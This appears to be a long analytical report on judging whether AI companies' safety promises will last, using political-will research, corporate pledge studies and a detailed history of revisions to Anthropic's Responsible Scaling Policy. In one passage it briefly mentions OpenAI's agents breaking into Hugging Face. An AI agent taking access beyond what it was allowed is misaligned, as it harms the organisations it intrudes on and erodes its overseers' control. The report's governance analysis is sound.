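A set of decision makers is sufficient if its members can get the policy adopted and carried out without someone else blocking it. To identify them, Post and colleagues borrow the idea of veto players, the people whose agreement or indifference is necessary to change the status quo. In their example, the American health-care reform of 2009 and 2010, supporters in practice needed sixty senators to end debate and force a vote. When the Democrats lost a seat in Massachusetts, the remaining supporters still backed the reform but were too few to end debate,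 so the party had to find another route through Congress.

At an AI company, the equivalent question is who can stop a launch and who can overrule that person. A head of safety who can only give advice is not a veto player. A chief executive who controls the board may be the only veto player. If so, the company resembles the autocracies where, according to Post and colleagues, political will is virtually the intention of the autocrat.

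The rule for reaching a decision can matter as much as anyone's convictions. Suppose three executives decide whether to hold back a dangerous model, and each has a 70% chance of favouring a delay when a rival is about to launch. If their judgements are independent and any one of them can stop the release, the company holds the model back 97% of the time. If the majority decides, it does so 78% of the time, and if all three must agree to a delay, only 34%. Real executives' judgements are not independent, since the same rival worries all of them, and the chief executive may be able to dismiss the other two. A veto would therefore stop the release less than 97% of the time, but an outsider should still find out whether the company launches or waits when its executives disagree.

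Decision makers also need to agree on what the problem is. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly, faced a serious funding shortfall for years. Post and colleagues argue that reform stalled partly because politicians saw the shortfall more as an electoral problem than a policy problem. Something similar could happen with a model that is good at hacking. The board might worry about attacks on hospitals, the chief executive about bad headlines and the head of product about a late launch. All of them could sign the same safety framework, but the chief executive might drop it as soon as a public relations campaign ended the bad headlines.

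Post and colleagues suggest detecting agreement by checking whether influential people describe the problem in similar terms. This test works less well for a company than for a legislature, because one communications department may write everybody's statements. Board minutes and sworn testimony would be better evidence.

Committed support is the hardest part to establish, and the three researchers concede that it is often impossible to know what people intend. They recommend indirect evidence, such as the incentives decision makers face, the analytical work they pay for, how embarrassing a reversal would be, and above all who can put pressure on them. A politician's key constituents can be a better guide to her intentions than her speeches. For an executive, the equivalent groups are investors, large customers and staff who might resign. A bonus that depends on the launch date is also relevant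 evidence.

The solution must also be potentially effective. Post and colleagues ask observers to look for signs that a policy's supposed supporters are undermining it, not to predict whether it will succeed. Governments set up anti-corruption agencies and then deny them money or powers. They dismiss a scapegoat and leave the system alone, or study an issue "to death". An AI company could do the same by giving its testing team too few people to finish before a launch, by firing one manager after a bad release without changing who approves releases, or by commissioning paper after paper on where to set a danger threshold.

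### Signs an outsider can observe

Derick Brinkerhoff, who studies the management of public reforms, defines political will as the commitment of actors to take actions toward a set of objectives "and to sustain the costs of those actions over time". Sustaining costs over time is very close to what makes an AI company's commitment durable.

Brinkerhoff's *Identifying and Assessing Political Will for Anti-Corruption Efforts* (1999) listed five characteristics of political will. His *Unpacking the concept of political will to confront corruption* (2010), written for the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre, listed seven, with separate entries for resources and learning, which he had earlier put under continuity of effort. The right-hand column below applies his list to companies, which he did not do.

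| Indicator | A good sign in a government | A comparable sign in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Some of the push for reform comes from inside the country | The company proposed the safeguard before a scandal or a government forced it to |
| Sound choice of policy | Officials weighed the options, costs and likely results themselves | The company worked out what a test would catch and what a delay would cost |
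| Mobilisation of stakeholders | Officials win over legislators, firms and citizens | Safety managers win over product teams and investors before a launch is at stake |
| Public commitment and resources | The government states its goals and assigns money to them | Staff, budget and computing time match the promise |
| Credible sanctions | Officials enforce the rules on everyone | A manager who skips a required test loses a bonus or a job, even if the launch was a success |
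| Continuity of effort | Work goes on for years, not in bursts | The programme survives a new chief executive and a bad quarter |
| Learning and adaptation | Officials track progress and adjust the programme | The company replaces tests that miss dangers and records its reasons |

Sanctions and continuity bear most directly on durability. Symbolic or selective enforcement suggests half-hearted will, according to the U4 brief, so one well-publicised dismissal is weak evidence of commitment. Punishing someone the company depends on heavily would be stronger evidence. One-off efforts count against a government's political will, and they should count against a company's too. OpenAI, for example, dissolved a safety team less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power.

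Initiative, meaning who proposed the commitment, is easier to misread. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does better on this indicator than the 2023 commitments, because Anthropic wrote the policy itself, whereas the White House pushed for the commitments. But a company that drafts its own promise can also make it easy to keep. Brinkerhoff adds that some governments have gradually become committed to reforms they did not initiate. So although an incident prompted OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which it made only after its agents broke into Hugging Face, we can't tell from this whether the promise will last.

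Learning makes durability harder to judge, because a company can describe almost any retreat as a lesson. Brinkerhoff gives no rule for telling genuine lessons from retreats. A reasonable check is whether the company's lessons ever make its rules stricter.

He also warns against using one indicator in place of the others. Public spending is easy to count, and analysts of poverty programmes have used it this way. Spending reflects both priorities and available resources, but it doesn't show whether anyone enforces the policy or whether the people who must carry it out support it.

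### Does the concept explain anything?

The most damaging objection to political will as an explanation is that it is circular. Duke Center for International Development's *Corruption and Political Will* points out that if a reform fails, nobody knows whether a lack of will was the cause, and if it works, people say that will "must have been present". Because this explanation fits either outcome, it can't predict which one will occur. Saying that a company kept a promise that was hard to keep because it was truly committed is just as empty if the kept promise is the only evidence of commitment.

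In 1999, Brinkerhoff addressed the problem of inferring political will from a reform's success by naming indicators in advance, so that an observer could assess will before the reform begins. Post and colleagues address it by defining will as an intention. Under their definition, a government can have political will and still fail, and success is at most evidence that the will existed earlier.

These replies remove only part of the circularity, because continuity of effort and the use of sanctions are themselves part of carrying out a reform. If political will is inferred from five years of steady effort, it cannot also explain why the effort was steady.

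An observer could test the indicators by making a dated record of who can veto a launch, how many testers the company employs and whom it has punished for breaking the rules, and then predicting whether the company will hold back its next dangerous model. If companies with good records on these points kept their promises no more often than others when keeping them required similar sacrifices, the indicators would be useless. Brinkerhoff called his framework preliminary and recommended testing it, and Post and colleagues described their health-care case as rudimentary. For now the indicators are informed suggestions about where to look, and adding them up into a score would be a mistake.

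### Unwilling or unable?

Critics also complain that talk of political will confuses motivation with capacity. A government may fail to prosecute corrupt officials because it doesn't want to or because it has no trained prosecutors. Motivation and capacity can also affect each other. The U4 brief cites Morrissey and Verschoor's (2006) observation that leaders who doubt their capacity to carry out a reform are less willing to commit to it, so incapacity can look like reluctance to outsiders.

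Brinkerhoff treats will and capacity as distinct but closely connected. Post and colleagues include capacity in their definition of political will, because otherwise a government could pass a law, withhold the money to carry it out, and still get credit for political will. Both positions make sense for companies once one asks who controls the missing capacity. If nobody has invented a reliable test for some dangerous ability, even the most willing company cannot run one. But if the test exists and the company has moved the engineers who could run it to another product, the company chose the shortage, and that counts as evidence of weak will.

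A summary of Duke research written for USAID, the American government's aid agency, separates five situations that people lump together as low political will. An official may profit personally from corruption. He may owe his position to allies who expect a share, or powerful businesses may control him. He may sincerely want reform but have powerful subordinates who block it. Or he may lack the money and expertise.

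Suppose an AI company launches a model without the outside tests it promised. The chief executive may own shares that will rise on the news, or may depend on directors who want growth above all. The company's cloud provider may have insisted on the date. The head of product may have bypassed a chief executive who wanted to wait, or the testing team may have been understaffed. Outsiders see the same missed tests in every case, but their forecast of whether the company will skip tests again should depend on the cause. Hiring can fix a staff shortage within months, while an executive who profits from early launches will have the same motive next time.

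### Whose will is it?

An organisation has no mind, so it is not obvious what it means for one to be willing. One solution, proposed in *Understanding 'Political Will'*, an appendix to a British government publication, is to define political will as an individual political actor's determination to produce a desired outcome. This definition is clear, but it leaves out most of what decides whether a policy survives. Post and colleagues reject defining political will by individuals because one person's determination amounts to political will only if that person is a dictator.

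In the U4 brief, Brinkerhoff writes that attributing will to a ministry or a whole government often leaves it vague "exactly who is committed to do what". Sentences that begin "OpenAI is committed to" or "Google believes" are vague in the same way. An outsider can replace them with claims about people: the chief executive has promised this, the board has approved that, and the head of product has said nothing.

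Even knowing what each person intends may not be enough, because what each will do depends on what she expects from the others. Keudel, Grimes and Huss (2023), who studied local authorities in Ukraine, adapted Post and colleagues' definition to require "mutually trusted commitments" among key actors. Two product heads, for example, might each be willing to delay a risky model if the other did. If neither trusts the other to delay, both launch, although both would have preferred to wait. *Understanding change as politics not political will*, another British government note, recommends treating a failure to act as a collective action problem of this kind, which it says can occur in any context.

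Some researchers would drop the term "political will". The Developmental Leadership Program's *Inside the black box of political will* replaces it with motivated individuals, the coalitions they form and their struggles over what counts as legitimate. This is probably an improvement for parliaments and ministries, but a company is closer to having a single will than a country is, because a chief executive can settle many disputes by giving an order. That makes it easier to say who decides, but it also means a commitment can disappear when one person leaves or changes their mind.

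### Coalitions and capacity

Signalling theory barely addresses that danger. Suppose two companies each give up the same revenue by keeping a dangerous model off the market for a year. The two decisions are equally strong as costly signals. But at one company the chief executive imposed the delay on reluctant colleagues, while at the other the chief executive, the board chair and the head of product all insisted on it.

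If each of these leaders has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, and the commitment lapses once no supporter remains at the top, a commitment with one supporter has about a 51% chance of lasting three years. With three supporters, the chance is about 98%, assuming departures are independent and the company replaces anyone who leaves with another supporter. A takeover or boardroom revolt could remove all three at once, so the real advantage is smaller, but the company with three supporters still deserves more credit for the same sacrifice.

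A costly signal is also better evidence of willingness than of competence. A company might give up months of sales to test a model and still employ nobody who knows how to find the model's flaws. Giving up the sales would show that it cares, but its promise to release only safe models would still be unreliable.

Looking inside a company is hard for outsiders, who can often see that a launch was delayed but rarely who argued for the delay. They also have to keep looking, because coalitions change. Hammergren found that Latin American projects often began with little support and built it along the way, through pilot schemes, training and visits abroad. She even thought that apathy at the top could help, since it let reforms take shape before powerful people noticed what they implied. A safety programme at an AI company might gain support in the same way, for instance if product managers discovered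 that the testers found faults they wanted to fix anyway. But managers who tolerate a programme because they haven't yet grasped how it could cause them problems may turn against it the first time it delays a launch.

Procedures can make up for some of this weakness. Post and colleagues describe how the United States closed surplus military bases in the late 1980s. Nearly everyone agreed that the country had too many, but each member of Congress fought to save the local one. So Congress set up a bipartisan commission to draw up a list. The president could only accept or reject the whole list, and Congress could stop the closures only by halting all of them. A company's board could do something similar by approving one set of safeguards for every model planned for release in the coming year. A product head could then argue against the whole package, but could not get an exemption for a single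 model in the week before its launch.

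## What happened to corporate pledges in other industries

Frontier safety frameworks are only a few years old, so nobody knows how well they will hold up over a decade. Companies in other industries have made public pledges for much longer, and researchers have studied what happened to those pledges.

These researchers often use the term decoupling, which means formally adopting a policy without changing practice. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977 after studying schools, where official standards satisfied governments and local communities but had little connection with what teachers did in class. Decoupling lets an organisation meet outsiders' expectations while its staff keep working as they prefer, and it needn't involve a lie.

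### Policies that stayed on paper

Meyer and Rowan showed that decoupling happens, but not which organisations are most likely to do it. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) looked for predictors by studying share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors, at 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. Investors at the time suspected managers of wasting spare cash on acquisitions and perks, and a buyback would return that cash to shareholders. A board would approve a plan to buy a stated number of shares, and the company would announce it. But the plans didn't say exactly when the company would buy, so it could then buy few shares or none.

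Buyback plans were fashionable, and the companies in the sample adopted 544 of them between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In an average year, a company with a plan bought only 9% of the shares the plan allowed. Across ten years of earlier plans, companies had on average left 57% of the shares unbought.

Companies whose chief executive had more power over the board carried out less of their buyback plans. Westphal and Zajac measured this power by how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how many shares the directors owned. They argue that a buyback takes away cash that managers would like to control, so a chief executive who can ignore the board will keep the cash.

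A company was also less likely to follow through on an announced buyback if its directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left buybacks unfinished, or if it had earlier adopted a share-based incentive plan for its chief executive and then granted few of the shares. Its own record of unfinished buybacks was a weaker predictor. Most of these associations were stronger where the chief executive was powerful, which suggests that people learn from others that announcing a policy is enough, and that those with enough power act on that lesson.

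The effects were modest. In the main model, companies whose chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average had yearly purchases about 0.4 percentage points lower, against the average of 9%. An outsider who knows only who controls the board therefore can't predict much about a single company. Companies can also have innocent reasons for dropping a buyback, such as a lawsuit or a price war. The two researchers controlled for cash flow, debt and performance, and argue that such random events wouldn't happen more often to companies with powerful chief executives. That seems right, but a buyback plan is closer to permission than to a promise, so companies that left shares unbought didn't always break their word.

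Investors did little to discourage the practice. In separate work, the same two researchers found no sign that the stock market valued buyback announcements less as evidence grew that companies were leaving such plans unfinished. They also studied chief executives' incentive plans at over 400 companies across ten years, and reported in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) that purely symbolic plans could win a positive reaction from shareholders and deter more substantial reforms.

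### A code of conduct without penalties

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the 1980s and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

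The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Members had to work continually on reducing waste, for example, but they chose their own targets, and a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but by the end of the 1990s it had expelled none.

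In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the reports that American law requires factories to file on how much of each toxic chemical they release. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

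In 1990 the members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they polluted more than comparable ones. Poor performers had good reasons to join, since membership offered them practical advice and some protection from critics. Economists call this tendency of poor performers to join adverse selection. In the following years, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

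King and Lenox are more confident that the programme failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. They also measured only toxic emissions, and members may have done better on other parts of the codes, such as preparing for emergencies.

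Over the same period, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A typical member could therefore truthfully report large cuts since signing, even though non-members were improving at least as fast. Responsible Care would have looked like a success if members had not been compared with non-members.

A similar scheme in the nuclear industry seems to have worked much better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to inspect its own plants. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", meaning people who can investigate a company properly and have no stake in the result. They offer this as a hypothesis, because the nuclear industry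 also had fewer companies and less competition.

The chemical industry later moved in this direction. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable" for something that had perhaps begun as a way to head off regulation.

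These changes address the lack of outside checks, but they don't show that members began to pollute less. An auditor can confirm that a factory has a system for reducing waste even if the waste hasn't fallen. To measure the effect of certification, someone has to compare members' emissions with other companies' before and after it began. Falling emissions alone wouldn't show that certification worked, since Lenox attributed the industry's long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

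### Targets that disappear

Companies in Responsible Care set their own goals, so they could hardly fail. Targets for greenhouse gas emissions should be easier to judge because they have a number and a date. But when 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention its target for that year. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the airline had instead set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

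Finnair's case was common. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Together these companies produced about 5% of the world's annual emissions. The data came from CDP, an organisation that collects companies' reports on their environmental impact. The researchers counted a target as failed if the company still reported it at the end but hadn't met it, and as disappeared if the company stopped reporting it earlier without having met it, but kept reporting to CDP on other matters.

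| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received news coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

Companies were therefore more than three times as likely to abandon a target silently as to report missing it. Counting only the companies that reported an outcome inflates the success rate, because 88% of them had met their target, compared with 61% of all companies that had set one.

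Some companies whose targets vanished seem to have replaced them with more ambitious ones. But when Jiang and colleagues compared the vanished targets that set a limit on total emissions with the companies' actual emissions, they found that 63% of these companies would have missed them. Only 12% of the companies that reported an outcome had failed, so silence is strong evidence of failure. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

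Targets disappeared most often in the energy industry, where about 39% of companies silently dropped theirs and only two reported a failure. They also disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. The researchers suggest that companies there face more pressure to succeed, which makes dropping a target more attractive than missing it. But fewer targets disappeared in countries with a freer press and at companies whose emissions attracted more media attention. These are correlations, but they suggest that disclosure rules help less if nobody reads the disclosures.

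Missing a target had few visible consequences. On average, Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Announcing a target, however, had improved both media coverage and ratings, so a company that wanted only these benefits had no reason to pursue the target afterward.

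The three failures that reached the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing company Gildan, and all three had admitted them in their own reports. Over roughly two weeks around the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's fell 4.2%, after adjusting for wider market movements. Two cases are too few to establish that the articles caused the falls. If they did, investors punished companies for admitting their failures but didn't punish those that kept quiet.

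The actual results may be somewhat worse than the table suggests. Companies reported their own progress, and those with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP. A company with several targets also counted as having achieved them if it met one and silently dropped another.

Investors seem able to recognise an expensive promise when a company announces it. In a 2025 working paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu examined 2,417 announcements from 2006 to 2023. Share prices fell by an average of 0.24% over the five days around an announcement. They fell further if an outside firm had checked the company's emissions figures or if the company had reported emissions for many years. Companies whose shares fell more went on to make larger cuts in emissions relative to their size. The simplest explanation is that investors expected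 these companies to spend money on meeting their targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu had found no reaction in an earlier study, but they could test only 90 announcements.

Executive pay may help explain who followed through. Among companies whose shares fell when they announced their pledges, only those that linked executives' pay to environmental or social goals went on to cut emissions significantly. Companies that already intend to cut emissions may be more likely to adopt such pay schemes, so the schemes may not cause the cuts. Either way, an outsider can look up how a company pays its executives long before its target falls due.

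### When the signatories say they had nothing to change

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, an association of leaders of large American companies. Since 1997 the association had held that corporations exist principally to serve their shareholders. The signatories committed to also serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities, and to protecting the environment.

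In the Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* (2019), the signatories said the old wording did not accurately describe how they already tried to run their companies, so they were not presenting the new wording as a change in conduct. Judging them only on improvement would therefore be unfair, because a company that had always treated its workers well would have nothing to improve.

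Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, tested both possibilities. They compared 141 of the signatories with other listed companies, weighted to match them in size and industry. Before signing, the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often than their peers and paid more in penalties. Their carbon emissions were no better and on some measures worse. After signing, they did not improve on any of these points relative to the other companies.

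The follow-up period was short. The main tests needed data from 2018 and 2020, and the pandemic made 2020 an unusual year for judging how companies treat their workers. The two researchers accept that signatories might improve later. They also cite an earlier finding by Bebchuk and Tallarita that almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards to approve the statement. Executives who planned to change how their companies made major decisions would probably have sought that approval.

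Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favourable conclusion. In their view, the statement was meant to tell investors what chief executives believe, without creating new obligations. They regard signing as a costly signal because a chief executive who signs and then acts against the statement risks public shaming. Insincere signatories are more likely to act against it, so signing should on average be riskier for them.

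Researchers found that in 2019 signatories had higher ratings for how they treated employees, communities and the environment, and that signing predicted further improvement in the ratings for employees and communities. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were also slightly more likely than other listed companies to stop doing business in Russia.

The two pairs of researchers disagree largely because they measured different things. Dammann and Lawrence used ratings from Refinitiv, a financial data company. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that Refinitiv rated signatories above their peers. But in earlier work they had found that such ratings rise with how much information a company volunteers and don't correlate with its legal violations or emissions. In the emissions research, companies' ratings also went up when they announced targets and didn't go down when they missed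 them. The ratings are therefore poor evidence that signatories behaved better.

The evidence about Russia is stronger because leaving meant giving up business. But the difference was slight, and the signatories include some of the best-known companies in America, which may have faced more pressure to leave than others. The argument that signing was a costly signal also assumes that someone will notice and shame a company that breaks its word. If news organisations covered only three of 88 missed emissions targets, they seem unlikely to notice when a company falls short of something as vague as "investing in our employees".

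Westphal and Zajac found in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994) that the first companies to adopt these plans were more likely to mean it, while later ones may have been seeking legitimacy. The Business Roundtable statement doesn't fit this pattern. Its original signatories had worse legal records than their peers, while the 59 companies that joined later were no different from companies that never signed. This comparison is weak because so few companies signed late, but it is enough to make the order of signing an unreliable guide to which AI companies are sincere.

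### Which findings apply to AI companies?

Silent abandonment probably carries over to AI most directly, because it only requires people to reward an announcement and then forget to check on it. It is less likely with famous promises. Critics compared OpenAI's embedded evaluators with what Altman had promised, for example. Far fewer people are likely to ask in 2026 how each company that signed up in 2023 has rewarded outsiders who find flaws in its models. To catch such cases, an outsider has to save each promise when the company makes it, look for the outcome later, and record when there isn't one. A scorecard that leaves out missing outcomes will make companies look more reliable than they are.

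The finding about powerful chief executives should also apply to AI companies to some extent. A promise to hold back a model limits a chief executive's freedom much as a buyback does, so a chief executive who can overrule the board has a motive and an opportunity to let the promise lapse. But the effect was small even across hundreds of companies.

There will never be hundreds of AI companies to study. Suppose six of the twelve on METR's list have strong boards and each has an 80% chance of keeping a certain promise, while the other six have weak boards and a 50% chance. There is still about a one in five chance that the companies with weak boards would keep at least as many promises as the others. An outsider will often learn more from a detailed account of what happened inside one company than from an average over twelve.

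The small number of AI companies does make each one easier to watch, which makes them more like nuclear plant operators than chemical companies. But they compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and no regulator can order a shutdown to enforce the White House accord of 2026.

AI safety policies are harder to judge by outcomes. King and Lenox could compare factories by the pollution they released, but the disasters these policies are meant to prevent are rare. A company will usually get through the year without a catastrophe whether or not it runs its tests. Outsiders therefore have to judge conduct, such as how long testers had and whether anyone acted on their findings. Conduct can also mislead, because Responsible Care members could follow every listed practice without becoming any cleaner than their competitors.

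The 61% figure is also a poor guide to how often AI companies will keep their promises. The average emissions target was a cut of 24%, and some companies may have been on course for that anyway as their equipment became more efficient. The figure may therefore include promises that took no extra effort to keep.

AI also changes much faster than factories do. The emissions targets in the study all ran for more than three years, while AI companies release new models every few months. This pace gives outsiders more chances to check whether a company keeps its word, but it also gives the company more chances to replace a promise and a better excuse for doing so. If a company replaces a promise, outsiders can still work out what the old one would have required on its due date and compare that with what the company did.

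## How written safety policies have changed under pressure

An outsider needs the original wording of an old promise to work out what it would have required. For frontier safety frameworks, this wording is fairly easy to find because companies usually date their versions, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) ends with a changelog. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the latest in August.

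### How to compare two versions

The first step in comparing two versions of a policy is to split the older one into separate obligations, each stating what the company must do and when, such as testing a model every three months. General statements like "We take security seriously" don't count. Each obligation can then be found in the newer version and marked as strengthened, weakened, clarified or removed. Companies tend to call their changes clarifications, so it helps to look for a realistic case in which the old wording required a test or a delay and the new wording doesn't. If there is one, the company has weakened the obligation.

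Each recorded change needs two dates, one for the change itself and one for when the obligation would first have applied. Loosening a rule a week before a launch looks much worse than loosening it years before it could matter, which may be routine revision.

Definitions need as much scrutiny as duties, because a company can leave a promise untouched and change the condition that triggers it. Changelogs help, but the company decides what goes into them. In October 2024, Anthropic greatly widened a clause that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was careless. Its changelog for that revision describes the "most notable changes" at length but doesn't mention the clause.

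### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. Each level had its own security measures and conditions for release. Anthropic said that if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

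Under this procedure, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) and every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

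Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause. This may have been the most useful sentence in the document for judging durability, because keeping cash in reserve and signing flexible contracts would have cost Anthropic money every year before any pause. Version 3.4 contains no similar promise.

Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models as part of the background risk when working out how much risk a model added, because the fact that those models pose a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The stated purpose was to avoid a race to the bottom.

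Outsiders had good reason to read all this as a promise that didn't depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, said the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause commitment perhaps its most notable aspect.

### Small changes under the same headline

The main promise in Anthropic's safety policy remained in place for more than two years, but the obligations under it changed considerably. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* both open by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

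Some of the changes in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, look like lessons from experience. Anthropic went from testing every three months to every six, explaining that the shorter interval had led its teams to run tests often when they should have been improving them. It added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It also stopped naming its tests in advance and committed to making a positive case that each model was far enough from the danger thresholds. That puts more of the burden of proof on Anthropic, but outsiders can no longer tell in advance which result would require a pause.

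The clause about competitors in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the most. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the 2024 wording, under which Anthropic "might lower" its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The 2023 exception had required a more extreme situation, something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe.

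Anthropic made two further changes shortly before the obligations they affected would have applied. Version 1.0 had committed it to working out its ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests by that point, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. In May, version 2.2 stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Until then Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Later that month, it turned on its ASL-3 protections for the first time.

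Anthropic said it excluded insiders because it was concerned about large numbers of people misusing a model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the model's safeguards than from theft. That may well be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023. It adopted the argument just as the stricter reading was about to become an engineering problem.

### What replaced the pause

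Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compare it with the previous version and find that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment but did not lower any safeguard already in place.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans, for example, to keep at least ASL-3 protections on models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. People had understood the old policy to require Anthropic, at higher safety levels, to have security strong enough to resist most state-backed hackers. The new policy makes that security a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

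Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals. One is to find flaws in its own safeguards better than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic will grade its progress publicly, but the goals are "not hard commitments". It says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it has failed to meet them.

The most substantial addition is the Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover every publicly available model and some that Anthropic uses only internally, and they must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, the report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of Anthropic's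 directors.

Appendix A contains what remains of the pause. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make that case, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

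None of this requires a delay if the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

Williams and Freund point out that the default has also reversed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors are careful or far behind. This matters because Anthropic often won't know what competitors are doing, as it concedes in the appendix. In those cases it would previously have kept the strong safeguards, but now it keeps the weaker ones.

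### Four amendments in five months

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026, and some of the amendments strengthened it. The Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also now disclose every redaction in the public version, though it says its previous report already did so.

Other amendments changed thresholds, and these are harder to classify as stricter or looser. In version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By version 3.4, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, which makes the policy stricter. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists through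 the whole process from design to release, which is harder to meet than significant help. An outsider can't tell from the text which change has the larger effect. She would have to check whether any of the next few models crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

In July, Anthropic made its threshold for automated AI research harder to reach. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In April, the pace of progress only had to be double what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Since July, it also has to be double the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Suppose AI would improve by 10 points a year on some index without AI's help, the best earlier pace was 14, and the current pace is 22. That would have counted as a doubling under the April rule, but the pace would now have to reach 28.

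Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not a steady pace. This is a fair point about what the threshold should measure. But the same threshold determines when a model counts as "highly capable", so raising it also postpones the point at which the promises to delay in Appendix A begin to apply and outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report becomes compulsory.

| Obligation | Change | Mark | When it would apply |
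|---|---|---|---|
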